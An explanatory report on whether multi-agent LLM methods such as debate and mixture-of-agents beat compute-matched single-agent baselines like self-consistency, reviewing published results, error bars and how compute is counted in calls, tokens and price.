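# Compute-matched baselines and inflated claims in multi-agent LLM research

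## What are debate, voting and agent teams, and what is a compute-matched baseline?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each call to the model yields one response. Since about 2022, researchers have looked for ways to get better answers from an existing model by calling it more often. One family of these methods uses several agents. An agent is one instance of a language model with its own prompt and its own context, which is the text the model can draw on as it writes. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages, or a program combines their outputs. In many experiments, these agents are copies of the same model. A single-agent system runs one line of reasoning in one context.

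Many papers report that groups of agents answer more accurately than a single agent. Groups also make more model calls, and extra calls can raise accuracy even when no agent reads another's work.

### Sampling and self-consistency

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question gets much the same answer every time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how often it picks less probable tokens. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, the chance of drawing that token is proportional to exp(z_i / T). As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. At T = 0.7, a common choice, sampling sometimes picks less probable tokens, so two runs on the same question can diverge early and produce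 different answers.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its intermediate steps before it answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a parking lot with three cars where two more arrive. The model writes that there are three cars, that two more arrive and that 3 + 2 = 5, and only then answers "5".

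Wang and colleagues' method, self-consistency, prompts the model for a chain of thought, samples several chains at a temperature above zero, and returns the most common final answer. The vote ignores the reasoning in each chain. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. Self-consistency with 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

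The label SC-k stands for self-consistency with k samples, so SC-9 draws nine. The last step is usually called majority voting, although the winning answer only needs more votes than any other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the correct answer can therefore win even if the model is right only three times in ten, provided that its wrong answers differ from one another. If most of its errors are the same wrong answer, more samples make that answer more likely to win. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work for essays, which are rarely identical.

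### A debate, step by step

In a debate, the agents read one another's answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two agents and a problem about a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The agents must find the total number of gems, which is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595.

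Each agent first answers alone. Agent 1 sets up a muddled equation, tries some values and settles on 225. Agent 2 works the problem through correctly and gets 595. A program then copies each agent's full response into the other's context, with an instruction to treat it as additional information and give an updated answer. Agent 1 now has the right number of rubies but subtracts 35 a second time when counting the emeralds, and gets 560. Agent 2 stays at 595. The program repeats this step with the new responses, and this time both agents answer 595.

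The debate ends with a vote. The code that Du and colleagues released takes each agent's last answer and returns the most common one, or, in a tie, whichever tied answer comes first in the list. The agents have usually agreed by then, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that they will agree or that their answer will be right. Du and colleagues found that some debates converged on a wrong answer, which the agents confidently affirmed. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

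In the treasure-chest problem, one agent had the right answer before the agents exchanged answers. Du and colleagues also report cases where every agent starts out wrong and the group still ends up right. A vote over those initial answers could not have produced the right answer, although a vote over more fresh samples might have.

The number of responses in a debate depends on whether the initial answers count as a round, and the literature is inconsistent on this. Du and colleagues start the first round after the initial answers in their paper's text, but label the initial answers as round 1 in its illustration. Their released code for GSM8K uses three agents and two rounds and counts the initial answers as the first round, which makes six responses. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the experiment, also with three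 agents and two rounds, but counted six responses after the first round and nine after the second. It is unclear which count produced the original GSM8K result, because the released scoring script opens a file whose name indicates three agents and three rounds. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, write that each agent gives one answer per round, which appears to include the initial answers.

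From here on, a round means one exchange and revision, not counting the initial answers. A debate with n agents and r rounds takes n(r + 1) responses. Three agents with two rounds produce nine, and the treasure-chest debate, with two agents and two rounds, produced six. This convention can decide whether a comparison is fair. If the initial answers counted as a round, three agents with two rounds would produce only six responses, and a rival method given six samples would have a third fewer than a debate that produced nine.

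### A different claim under the same name

"Debate" had an earlier meaning in AI safety research. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train and supervise systems whose work a human cannot check directly. Two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the proposal rests on the claim that in it "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Debate in this sense succeeds if the judge, who knows less than the debaters, picks the right side. The debaters do not pool their answers or vote.

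Researchers test that claim by measuring the judge's accuracy, often against a baseline called consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used human judges chosen so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. Results were mixed when weaker language models judged. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used only model judges, on programming and logic problems, in a format where a critic may agree or disagree with a proposed answer. Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The paper distinguishes this kind of debate from the kind that uses group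 discussion and majority voting.

Neither result directly shows whether debating agents answer questions better than one agent does. Hearing two sides may help a judge even if the debaters learn nothing from each other, and a group may improve its own score in ways that would not help an outside judge. The rest of this report examines the claim that debate improves the group's accuracy.

### Layers and teams

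Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged agents in layers. In the first layer, several models, called proposers, answer the question independently. Each agent in the next layer receives the question and all of those answers, with an instruction to combine them into one better response while bearing in mind that some may be biased or wrong. Later layers repeat this step, and in the last layer a single model, the aggregator, writes the final answer. The proposers can be different models or one model sampled several times. Because the final answer is newly written rather than chosen by vote, the method also works for open-ended requests. An agent receives answers only from the layer before it, whereas in a debate, as Wunderlich and colleagues note, the earlier exchanges stay in each agent's context, which grows with every round.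 With n proposers and l layers, the method generates n(l − 1) + 1 responses, or 16 with five proposers and four layers.

In an agent team with a leader, the agents divide the task, whereas in a debate every agent tackles the whole question. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a lead agent that plans the work, starts a subagent with a fresh context for each part, and combines the results. One subagent might look into market trends in Asia while another covers Europe. These agents have tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's definition of agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step, so the number of calls isn't fixed in advance. Anthropic says multi-agent systems use three to ten times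 as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The company has also seen human teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then find that better prompting of a single agent did just as well.

### The confound and the matched baseline

An experiment has a confound when its conditions differ in something besides the feature under study, and that other difference could produce the result by itself. A debate among three agents differs in two ways from a single agent that answers once. The debating agents read each other's arguments, and they produce six responses with one round of debate, or nine with two, while the single agent produces one.

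| Method | Responses per question | Does any agent read another response? |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | No |
| Self-consistency, SC-3 | 3 | No |
| Debate, three agents, one round | 6 | Yes |
| Debate, three agents, two rounds | 9 | Yes |
| Self-consistency, SC-9 | 9 | No |
| Mixture-of-agents, five proposers, four layers | 16 | Yes |

The second difference is substantial. PaLM-540B gained almost 18 points on GSM8K from sampling many answers and taking the most common one, with no communication. When a debate beats a single answer, sampling and voting may therefore account for the whole advantage.

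A compute-matched baseline is a simpler method that gets the same compute budget as the method under test. For a debate of nine responses, the natural choice is SC-9. Huang and colleagues argued for this kind of comparison because methods that revise their answers use several responses by design, so a fair baseline must use equivalent inference compute (the compute used to run the model, as opposed to training it). Since the debate and SC-9 use the same number of responses, that number cannot explain any advantage the debate has. If the debate has no advantage, the exchange has added nothing beyond plain sampling. A vote over three responses is a weaker control because it matches only the number of agents, and the debate still uses two or three times as many responses.

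Two methods that generate the same number of responses can still differ in how many tokens they use and how long they take. Nine debate responses use more input tokens than nine independent samples because the program copies earlier answers into the debating agents' contexts. They also take longer because each round has to wait for the previous one, while independent samples can all run at once.

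Two methods can also have equal budgets without using them equally well. Wunderlich and colleagues object that Huang and colleagues tested debate only with three agents and two rounds, when another division of the same budget might have worked better. The single agent can be at a similar disadvantage if its prompt is less informative. In some work on self-correction, where a model reviews and revises its own answer, Huang and colleagues traced the reported improvement to the revision prompt, which contained more informative task instructions than the original question. When they moved those instructions into the first prompt, the model did better without any revision. An experimenter could match the number of calls exactly and still miss such a difference in prompts.

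Self-consistency can't serve as a baseline for some tasks. When Du and colleagues had their agents write biographies of computer scientists, they left out the majority vote because the responses were not easy to compare. In such cases the experimenter has to find another way for one agent to use the same amount of compute. This is hardest with agent teams, because they produce reports or software and the number of calls varies from run to run.

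## What did the early papers claim, and against which baselines?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers introducing multi-agent methods mostly used GPT-3.5, the model then used in ChatGPT. They tested the methods on school mathematics, exam questions and translation, and reported gains of several percentage points, sometimes more than ten. Their baselines ranged from one answer with no special prompt to a vote over ten samples, and the apparent gain depends heavily on the baseline.

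### Du and colleagues' results

Du and colleagues ran debates among three copies of GPT-3.5, with what they call two rounds, and compared them with three baselines: a single answer, an answer that the model checked once itself (called reflection), and a majority vote over independent answers. Every method used the same starting prompt and the same questions.

One mathematics test used 100 questions from GSM8K, and the other used 100 arithmetic expressions such as 12+15*21+0-3*27. Three further tests measured factual accuracy. The first used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. In the second, the model had to name a legal chess move. In the third, it wrote biographies of 524 computer scientists, and ChatGPT checked them against facts from Wikipedia.

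The work exists as a preprint from May 2023 and as a conference paper from 2024. The majority vote differs between the two.

| Task | One answer (%) | Vote, 2023 version (%) | Vote, 2024 version (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 69.0 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | none | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | none | 36.0 | 45.2 |
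| Biographies | 66.0 | none | none | 73.8 |

The 2023 preprint does not state how many answers were put to the vote, but its description implies one from each of three agents, while the debate used six or nine responses. The factual tasks had no vote to compare with, so a reader could not tell how much of the improvement came from extra responses.

In the 2024 version, Du and colleagues used six answers in the vote "to match the cost" of the debate, and added voting baselines for MMLU and chess. On arithmetic, the vote's accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.0%, which cut the debate's lead from 12.8 points to 6.8. On GSM8K, the lead stayed at 4 points. The baseline is matched only if the debate also produced six answers, and the token counts suggest that it did. A single GSM8K answer averaged 112 tokens and the six independent answers came to 660, while all the responses in a debate came to 524,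 which fits six responses better than nine.

Du and colleagues also found that arithmetic accuracy rose as they added agents or rounds. Each addition also increased the number of responses, so this trend cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effect of sampling. A much larger vote, over 50 answers, gives some idea of what sampling alone can do. It reached 92.0% on arithmetic, ten points above the three-agent debate, and 85.0% on GSM8K, the same as that debate. On MMLU, accuracy stayed at 67.0% despite the extra votes. A ten-agent debate scored 96.0% on arithmetic, 89.0% on GSM8K and 71.0% on MMLU. It beat the 50-answer vote on all three with fewer responses, which is the paper's best evidence that debate can use a budget better than voting.

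### How much the error bars allow

The scores come with error bars, such as 85.0 ± 3.5 for debate on GSM8K and 81.0 ± 3.9 for the vote. These match one standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary with a different sample of questions. For a method that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.81 and n = 100, that is about 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points.

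The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On GSM8K this is √(3.5² + 3.9²), or about 5.2 points. Debate's 4-point lead is less than one standard error, and the usual threshold for a clear difference is about two. The data are consistent with anything from a 6-point disadvantage for debate to a 14-point advantage. Du and colleagues repeated the comparison on other samples of GSM8K questions, and debate led by 4, 5 and 8 points on the three samples. If the samples do not overlap, the average lead of 5.7 points is about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive. Huang and colleagues later ran their replication on a much larger set of questions.

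The arithmetic result from 2023 looked firmer. If each method answered 100 questions, the debate's 12.8-point lead over the three-answer vote is about 2.1 standard errors. Du and colleagues report an error of ± 2.3 for the debate, smaller than the ± 3.9 that 100 questions would give. The debate's score of 81.8% is also impossible on exactly 100 questions scored once, so they may have used more questions or averaged several runs. With their reported error, the lead is 2.5 standard errors. The lead is clear either way, but the debate used at least twice as many responses as the vote. Its lead over the six-answer vote is 6.8 points, which is only 1.5 standard errors even with the smaller error.

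On MMLU, the debate's lead over the vote is 0.6 standard errors. For legal chess moves, the lead is 2.3 standard errors using the reported error bars, which fit a test of about 300 questions. The appendix says there were 100 questions, which would reduce the lead to 1.3. The biography result is a clear improvement over a single draft, at 7.8 points or about 2.5 standard errors, but the experiment does not show whether merging several drafts without discussion would have done as well.

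These calculations treat the two scores as independent, although both methods answered the same questions. A paired comparison, which uses only the questions where the methods' results differ, might detect a smaller real difference, but it requires both methods' results for each question.

Debate scored above the majority vote in every comparison that Du and colleagues report, including those with GPT-4 and with a small Llama model from Meta. The largest lead with GPT-4 was on MATH, a set of competition problems, where debate scored 56.0% and the vote 45.0%. Many of these comparisons share questions or models, so they are not independent, but chance alone is a less plausible explanation for a series of leads than for one.

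Another experiment kept the agents and rounds the same but showed each agent only the others' final answers, without the reasoning. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 81.6% on GSM8K, almost exactly the score of the vote, and from 71.1% to 63.0% on MMLU. With 100 questions, these drops are also within the noise. Still, the experiment tests the right thing, because it changes what the agents tell each other without changing the number of responses.

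### What the other early papers compared against

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that later comparisons call Multi-Persona. Two agents argue opposing sides, and a third judges the debate and decides when to stop. Liang and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness of reflection: a model that has settled on a wrong answer tends to keep it when it reviews its own work.

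One early paper tested multi-agent debate on questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down at 3, and the model must find her average speed. The right answer is 1.5, because she spends longer on the way up, but it is tempting to average the two speeds and answer 2. On 50 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 20% with a direct answer, 24% with chain of thought, 30% with self-consistency and 36% with debate. Debate's lead over self-consistency was three questions. In a later version of the paper, with 200 questions, debate scored 37.0% and self-consistency 29.5%, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors.

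Liang and colleagues do not say how many samples they used for the self-consistency score, so a reader cannot tell whether the budgets match. They do report that debate generated 2.46 times as many tokens as one chain of thought, so a vote over three samples would have generated slightly more text than debate.

When Du and colleagues tested Liang and colleagues' method against their own version of debate, Liang's method scored 51.5% on arithmetic, 61.0% on GSM8K and 46.0% on MMLU, below a single answer on all three. Liang and colleagues had reported that it raised the GSM8K score from 70.2% with chain of thought to 73.8%. The results of procedures called "debate" can evidently differ more from each other than from the baseline.

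*Exchange-of-Thought* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) has the most careful baselines among these papers. Yin and colleagues connected three copies of GPT-3.5 in four communication patterns, such as a ring in which each agent reads only its neighbour's answer. Each message carried a confidence score based on how often the agent had changed its answer, and the exchange stopped once a majority agreed. They compared this method with self-consistency at three, five and ten samples. On the dataset for which they report the number of rounds, most exchanges ended within three rounds, counting the initial answers. Those exchanges therefore used at most nine responses, compared with ten in the largest self-consistency baseline.

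Over six sets of mathematics problems, a single chain of thought averaged 81.7%, self-consistency with ten samples 86.6%, and the four communication patterns between 87.2% and 87.5%. Communication therefore gained almost six points over the single chain but less than one over self-consistency. Most of the smaller gain came from one dataset. The ring pattern, which had the highest average, beat self-consistency by 4.5 points on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, but led by less than a point on three of the other datasets and tied on the remaining two. On GSM8K, the best pattern scored 89.0%, compared with 89.2% for ten-sample self-consistency using worked examples with more reasoning steps.

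Yin and colleagues also argue that their method is cheap. On GSM8K it cost 20% less than a five-sample vote and scored about three points higher. It also scored close to a ten-sample vote that used the more elaborate examples, at a seventh of the cost. They also report that it beat a ten-sample vote on two sets of commonsense questions and a test of reasoning about dates. Their evidence for communication therefore extends beyond the mathematics average, although ordinary sampling accounts for most of the improvement on mathematics.

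Other well-known papers used weaker or different comparisons. In *ChatEval* (2023), Chan, Chen and colleagues had several agents discuss the quality of a model's answers and compared their verdicts with those of a single judge. *AgentVerse* (2023) compared groups of agents with a single agent in the same framework. The Mixture-of-Agents paper compared its layered system with individual models and with a selector that picked one of the proposed answers instead of writing a new one. Beating one judge, agent or model doesn't show whether a method would also beat several independent attempts by the same model. Despite its title, *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) used agents that never communicate. Its method draws many samples from a model and takes a vote, so its gains from adding agents are evidence for the strength of the sampling baseline.

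### A ladder of baselines

These baselines rule out different explanations for a reported gain, and the table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to beat. Best-of-n, in the fifth row, draws n responses and keeps the one that a verifier (a program or model that scores answers) rates highest.

| Baseline for the single agent | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | The whole system improves on the model's first attempt, for whatever reason |
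| Chain of thought | The gain is more than the effect of writing out steps |
| Well-tuned prompt | The gain is more than the effect of better instructions or examples |
| Self-consistency at equal budget | The gain is more than repeated sampling and a vote would give |
| Best-of-n with a verifier | The agents do more than supply candidates for that verifier to choose from |
| Longer thinking | Several contexts use the budget better than one long line of reasoning |
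| Larger model | A team of smaller models can replace the larger one, provided that it costs less |

A method that beats one baseline may still lose to another that uses less compute. A debate could beat a ten-sample vote that used a poor prompt, then lose to a single answer from a better prompt.

Yin and colleagues point out that three communicating copies of GPT-3.5 beat a single GPT-4 on two of the six mathematics datasets. Their own results show that GPT-3.5 with a plain three-sample vote also beat GPT-4 on those two datasets. The comparison is useful evidence of what a cheaper model can do, but the model did not need communication to do it. GPT-4 averaged 90.5% over all six datasets, more than any GPT-3.5 method.

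A best-of-n baseline is weak if its verifier chooses badly. Liang and colleagues tested best-of-n on translating ambiguous Chinese sentences, such as one in which "eating up" an enemy division means destroying it. They sampled four translations from GPT-3.5 and had an automatic quality scorer choose one. According to human raters, this resolved 63.5% of the ambiguities, compared with 62.5% for a single translation. Debate resolved 79.5%, more than GPT-4's 68.5%. The low best-of-n score could mean that good translations were rare among the four candidates or that the scorer failed to recognise them. A better scorer might have narrowed debate's large lead.

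These early experiments rarely included longer thinking. Models that can spend a large, adjustable number of thinking tokens on a question became common only later.

### What a better prompt can do

In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the multi-agent advantage remains when the single agent has a well-tuned prompt, an inexpensive baseline that is easy to overlook. They ran GPT-3.5 on 100 GSM8K questions, 100 commonsense questions from ECQA, and all 460 questions of FOLIO-wiki, a logic test in which the model judges from given premises whether a statement is true, false or unknown. They compared a single agent with Du and colleagues' debate, Liang and colleagues' debate, and CMD, their own group discussion method, in which six agents split into two groups.

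The prompt had three optional parts: a detailed task description, a description of the answer format, and one worked example. The task description mattered on FOLIO-wiki because the model often confused "false" with "unknown". The worked example labelled each premise and cited the labels at every step of the argument. The single agent and the discussing agents received the same parts.

| Method | Average without example (%) | Average with example (%) |
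|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 67.4 | 75.4 |
| Debate, three agents | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| Debate, six agents | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| Liang and colleagues' debate | 63.4 | 70.0 |
| CMD, six agents | 70.8 | 74.5 |

These are averages over the three datasets. The paper reports 75.6% for the single agent with an example, but that agent's three scores of 67.0%, 83.0% and 76.1% average 75.4%.

Without an example in the prompt, three-agent debate led the single agent by about four points. Adding one example raised the single agent's score by eight points and the debate's by only two, putting the single agent slightly ahead. Wang and colleagues conclude that discussion helps when the prompt contains no example. But in their detailed FOLIO-wiki results, a clear statement of the task was enough to remove that advantage. With both descriptions but no example, the single agent scored 73.9% and every discussion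 method scored between 70.0% and 72.0%.

The differences between the methods are again small compared with the noise. A score near 80% has a standard error of 4 points on 100 questions and about 2 points on the 460 FOLIO-wiki questions. With the full prompt, CMD leads by 1.3 points on FOLIO-wiki, which is well within that error. The results support rough equality better than a win for the single agent.

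The groups, however, had much larger budgets than the single agent. The single agent answered once, while the discussions could run for three rounds, counting the initial answers, which allows nine responses from three agents and eighteen from six. Wang and colleagues showed that a single response with a good example could match methods that used many times more responses. They did not include self-consistency, so their experiment cannot show how a vote would have compared.

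Mixing models produced much the same result. Without examples, teams of GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Bard averaged 76.1% and 76.9% with two discussion methods, while Gemini Pro, the best of the three models, averaged 74.4% alone. With examples, the teams scored 78.4% and 78.7%, and Gemini Pro alone scored 78.6%.

Du and colleagues had also tried worked examples and found that debate kept its lead. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 81.0% on their GSM8K questions with one answer, 84.0% with a vote and 89.0% with debate, the same 8-point lead over a single answer as without examples. Wang and colleagues found a 2-point deficit for three-agent debate on GSM8K when they supplied an example. Each experiment used 100 questions and a different release of GPT-3.5, so sampling noise could account for much of the disagreement. A good prompt can close the gap in some settings, but these two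 experiments are too small to show that it usually does.

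## How is compute counted, and how much does the unit matter?

Researchers count compute in several units, and the choice of unit can more than double the size of a matched baseline. Suppose a question has 100 tokens and every answer has 300. Three agents answer the question and then hold two rounds of debate. In each round, every agent reads the question and all three previous answers. To match this debate, self-consistency gets 9 samples if compute is counted in calls, about 12 if it is counted in price, and 22 if it is counted in total tokens.

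### One debate in eight units

The input to a call is the text the model reads, and the output is the text it writes. The three initial answers take 300 input tokens and 900 output tokens. In a debate round, each agent reads 100 + 3 × 300 = 1,000 tokens and writes 300, so the round adds 3,000 input tokens and 900 output tokens. The whole debate takes 9 calls, 6,300 input tokens and 2,700 output tokens.

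One self-consistency sample reads 100 tokens and writes 300, so nine samples match the debate in both calls and output tokens. The debate uses 9,000 tokens in total and a sample uses 400, so matching total tokens allows 22 samples. To match price, suppose an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token. The debate's 2,700 output tokens and 6,300 input tokens then cost as much as 2,700 + 6,300/5 = 3,960 output tokens, and a sample costs as much as 320, so the same money buys 12 samples.

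| Unit | Who has reason to use it | Samples that match the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | An experimenter who must fix the budget in advance | 9 |
| Output tokens | Someone for whom writing costs far more than reading | 9 |
| Thinking tokens | A researcher comparing ways to organise reasoning | 9, if every answer contains equally long reasoning |
| Price | A customer of a model provider | 12 |
| Total tokens | A researcher who wants a measure independent of price lists | 22 |
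| Arithmetic operations | An operator whose processors are the bottleneck | About 22 |
| Memory transfer | An operator whose processors spend their time waiting for data | About 9 |
| Elapsed time | A user waiting for the answer | No fixed number |

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) matches systems by the number of thinking tokens, which exclude prompts and final answers. This unit favors debate because it doesn't count the tokens agents process when they read one another's answers.

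The two hardware units differ because a model reads and writes in different ways. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the arithmetic for each generated token at two operations per model parameter, plus an amount that grows with context length. Reading a token takes similar arithmetic, so the total arithmetic depends roughly on total tokens. But a model can read a whole prompt in one pass, whereas it writes its answer one token at a time. For every token it writes, the processor must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with the stored results for the text so far. Memory transfer therefore depends mostly on output tokens, and debate's longer contexts add somewhat to it.

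*Kinetics* (2025) criticises earlier research on inference compute for largely overlooking this memory bottleneck. The amount of stored context can matter even when accuracy stays the same. For example, *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search method that shares stored results between lines of reasoning. It needed up to 1.8 times less storage than an earlier method and ran 1.4 times faster, with no loss of accuracy.

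Elapsed time doesn't convert to a fixed number of samples. Self-consistency needs one sequential step, while the debate needs three, each lasting until its slowest agent finishes. With enough hardware, self-consistency could draw hundreds of samples before the debate finished. Faster service also costs more. *Flagship models*, an OpenAI price list from late 2026, puts the fastest service for GPT-6.2 Astra at three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027.

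### Why debate reads so much

In a debate with n agents, r rounds, a question of q tokens and answers of a tokens each, the agents write n(r + 1)a tokens and read n(r + 1)q + rn²a. The n² term appears because each of the n agents reads n answers per round, so doubling the number of agents doubles the output but quadruples the text that the program copies between them.

This formula assumes that agents see only the latest answers. If they also keep earlier exchanges in their contexts, the last term becomes n²a × r(r + 1)/2, so the input also grows with the square of the number of rounds. The table applies both formulas to the same question and answer lengths and rounds down to whole samples.

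| Debate | Calls | Input tokens | Samples at equal price | Samples at equal total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, one round | 6 | 3,300 | 7 | 12 |
| Three agents, two rounds | 9 | 6,300 | 12 | 22 |
| Three agents, two rounds, full history | 9 | 9,000 | 14 | 29 |
| Six agents, two rounds | 18 | 23,400 | 31 | 72 |

For a small debate, the unit changes the baseline by a factor of about two. With six agents the factor is four.

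Real answers also vary in length, so two methods that make the same number of calls can produce different amounts of output. In Du and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, the debate produced about a fifth less output than six independent answers.

### Caching and batching

Late-2026 prices fit the assumption that input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the same prices for Claude Fable 5.2. At these rates, the three-agent debate costs about 16 cents and one sample about 1.3 cents.

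Prompt caching can make a debate cheaper. The provider can store the intermediate results that a model computes for each prompt token, and a later call that begins with exactly the same text can reuse them at a discount. On Fable 5.2, storing a token costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reusing it costs a fortieth of that price. Suppose all three agents receive an identical 1,000-token prompt in each round. The first call in each round stores the prompt and the other two reuse it, so the input for the two rounds costs the same as 2,600 ordinary input tokens instead of 6,000. The money spent on the debate would then buy 10 samples instead of 12.

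In practice, a debate can easily miss this saving. OpenAI caches only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens on its recent models, so these prompts would fall just short, while Anthropic's minimum for Fable 5.2 is 512. Anthropic makes a stored prompt available only once the first response has begun, so calls from three agents that start at the same moment are all charged at full price. Agents with different role descriptions cannot share a stored prompt if those descriptions come first.

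Providers also give discounts to customers who can wait. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount on input and output for batch requests. If both methods use the discount, the debate still costs as much as 12 samples. But all the self-consistency samples can go in one batch, while the debate needs three batches in succession. OpenAI takes 40% off some background requests with an eight-hour completion window, so a three-step debate could take up to 24 hours. If an experimenter ran the debate at Anthropic's standard price and self-consistency at its batch price, the cost of the debate would buy 24 samples.

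Batching also affects an operator's costs. When a processor handles several requests together, it can fetch the model's parameters once for all of them. On an otherwise idle machine, nine samples generated in parallel need about 300 fetches, one for each token position. The debate needs about 900, because it can generate only three answers at a time. On a busy machine, most of this difference disappears because other customers' requests fill the batches.

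### The first systematic comparison at matched budgets

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic comparison of reasoning strategies to account for their budgets. Two earlier papers had related accuracy to calls or tokens, but each for a single strategy. Wang and colleagues compared seven, including self-consistency and debate. Their main tests used 100 questions from each of five datasets, covering mathematics, common sense and questions that require several facts. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and repeated the debate comparison on three open models.

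Each question had a budget of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens. Self-consistency used 20 samples. Debate used 18 calls over two rounds with six agents. Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again, used 19 calls.

Self-consistency generally did better than the other methods on four of the five datasets and about as well on the fifth, HotpotQA. Debate and self-consistency had the same curve for the first six calls, because six agents that have not yet read one another's answers are just six samples. After that, self-consistency kept improving while debate levelled off. The agents' answers also became less varied with each round, which Wang and colleagues suggest made the group more likely to settle on a wrong answer.

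Counting tokens instead of calls made debate look even worse, because debate uses so many input tokens. Based on the formula for debate's input, a debate of this size with 100-token questions and 300-token answers uses as many tokens as 72 samples.

Wang and colleagues also built a strategy to show how counting calls can mislead. It was designed to get four responses from each call, so 15 calls could yield 60 attempts at a problem from the MATH dataset. The strategy appeared to beat self-consistency when compute was counted in calls, but it never did when both methods used the same number of tokens.

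One elaborate strategy, tree-of-thoughts, did better than a larger budget alone could explain. The model proposes partial solutions, rates them and continues from the most promising. Wang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4 on 100 puzzles that involve combining four numbers to make 24. The top answer from tree-of-thoughts was right on 74% of the puzzles, compared with 17% for self-consistency with 100 samples. Only 56% of the puzzles had a correct answer anywhere among those 100 samples, so even a perfect method of choosing among them would have scored lower than tree-of-thoughts.

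The tree-of-thoughts run cost $159.87 when GPT-4 both proposed and rated the steps, and $33.53 when GPT-3.5 rated them instead. The share of puzzles with at least one correct solution fell only from 76% to 72%. Price is the sensible unit here because a GPT-4 token cost 15 to 30 times as much as a GPT-3.5 token, and a token count would treat them as equal. Token counts have the same problem with any team that mixes models.

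With 100 questions per dataset, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so a small gap between two curves means little by itself. The result is more convincing because it recurred across datasets and models.

Wang and colleagues recommended total tokens as the most complete unit, partly because many providers then charged the same for input and output. That reason has weakened. At current prices, the three-agent debate costs a customer as much as 12 samples but uses as many total tokens as 22, so total tokens overstate what a debate costs.

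Later work supports the finding for newer models but narrows its scope. Tran and Kiela found that a single agent usually matched or beat five multi-agent designs, except when the thinking budget was too small for useful reasoning. Wunderlich and colleagues matched methods by estimated run time and tried many team sizes. They found that debate and mixture-of-agents could beat self-consistency at larger budgets, but they still recommend self-consistency for budgets up to three times that of a single chain of thought.

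### A budget cap is not a budget spent

Two methods can have the same compute cap and still use very different amounts. Tran and Kiela limited the thinking tokens for each question and recorded how many the open models used. The table shows their results for one of these models, Qwen3-30B, on FRAMES, a set of factual questions that take several steps to answer. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

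| Cap | Single agent: tokens used | Accuracy (%) | Debate: tokens used | Accuracy (%) | Ensemble: tokens used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 474 | 24.0 | 500 | 20.6 | 500 | 19.3 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 25.2 | 1,000 | 22.8 | 1,000 | 21.0 |
| 2,000 | 1,103 | 25.0 | 1,944 | 23.2 | 1,964 | 23.0 |
| 10,000 | 1,307 | 26.3 | 4,061 | 24.0 | 5,571 | 26.3 |

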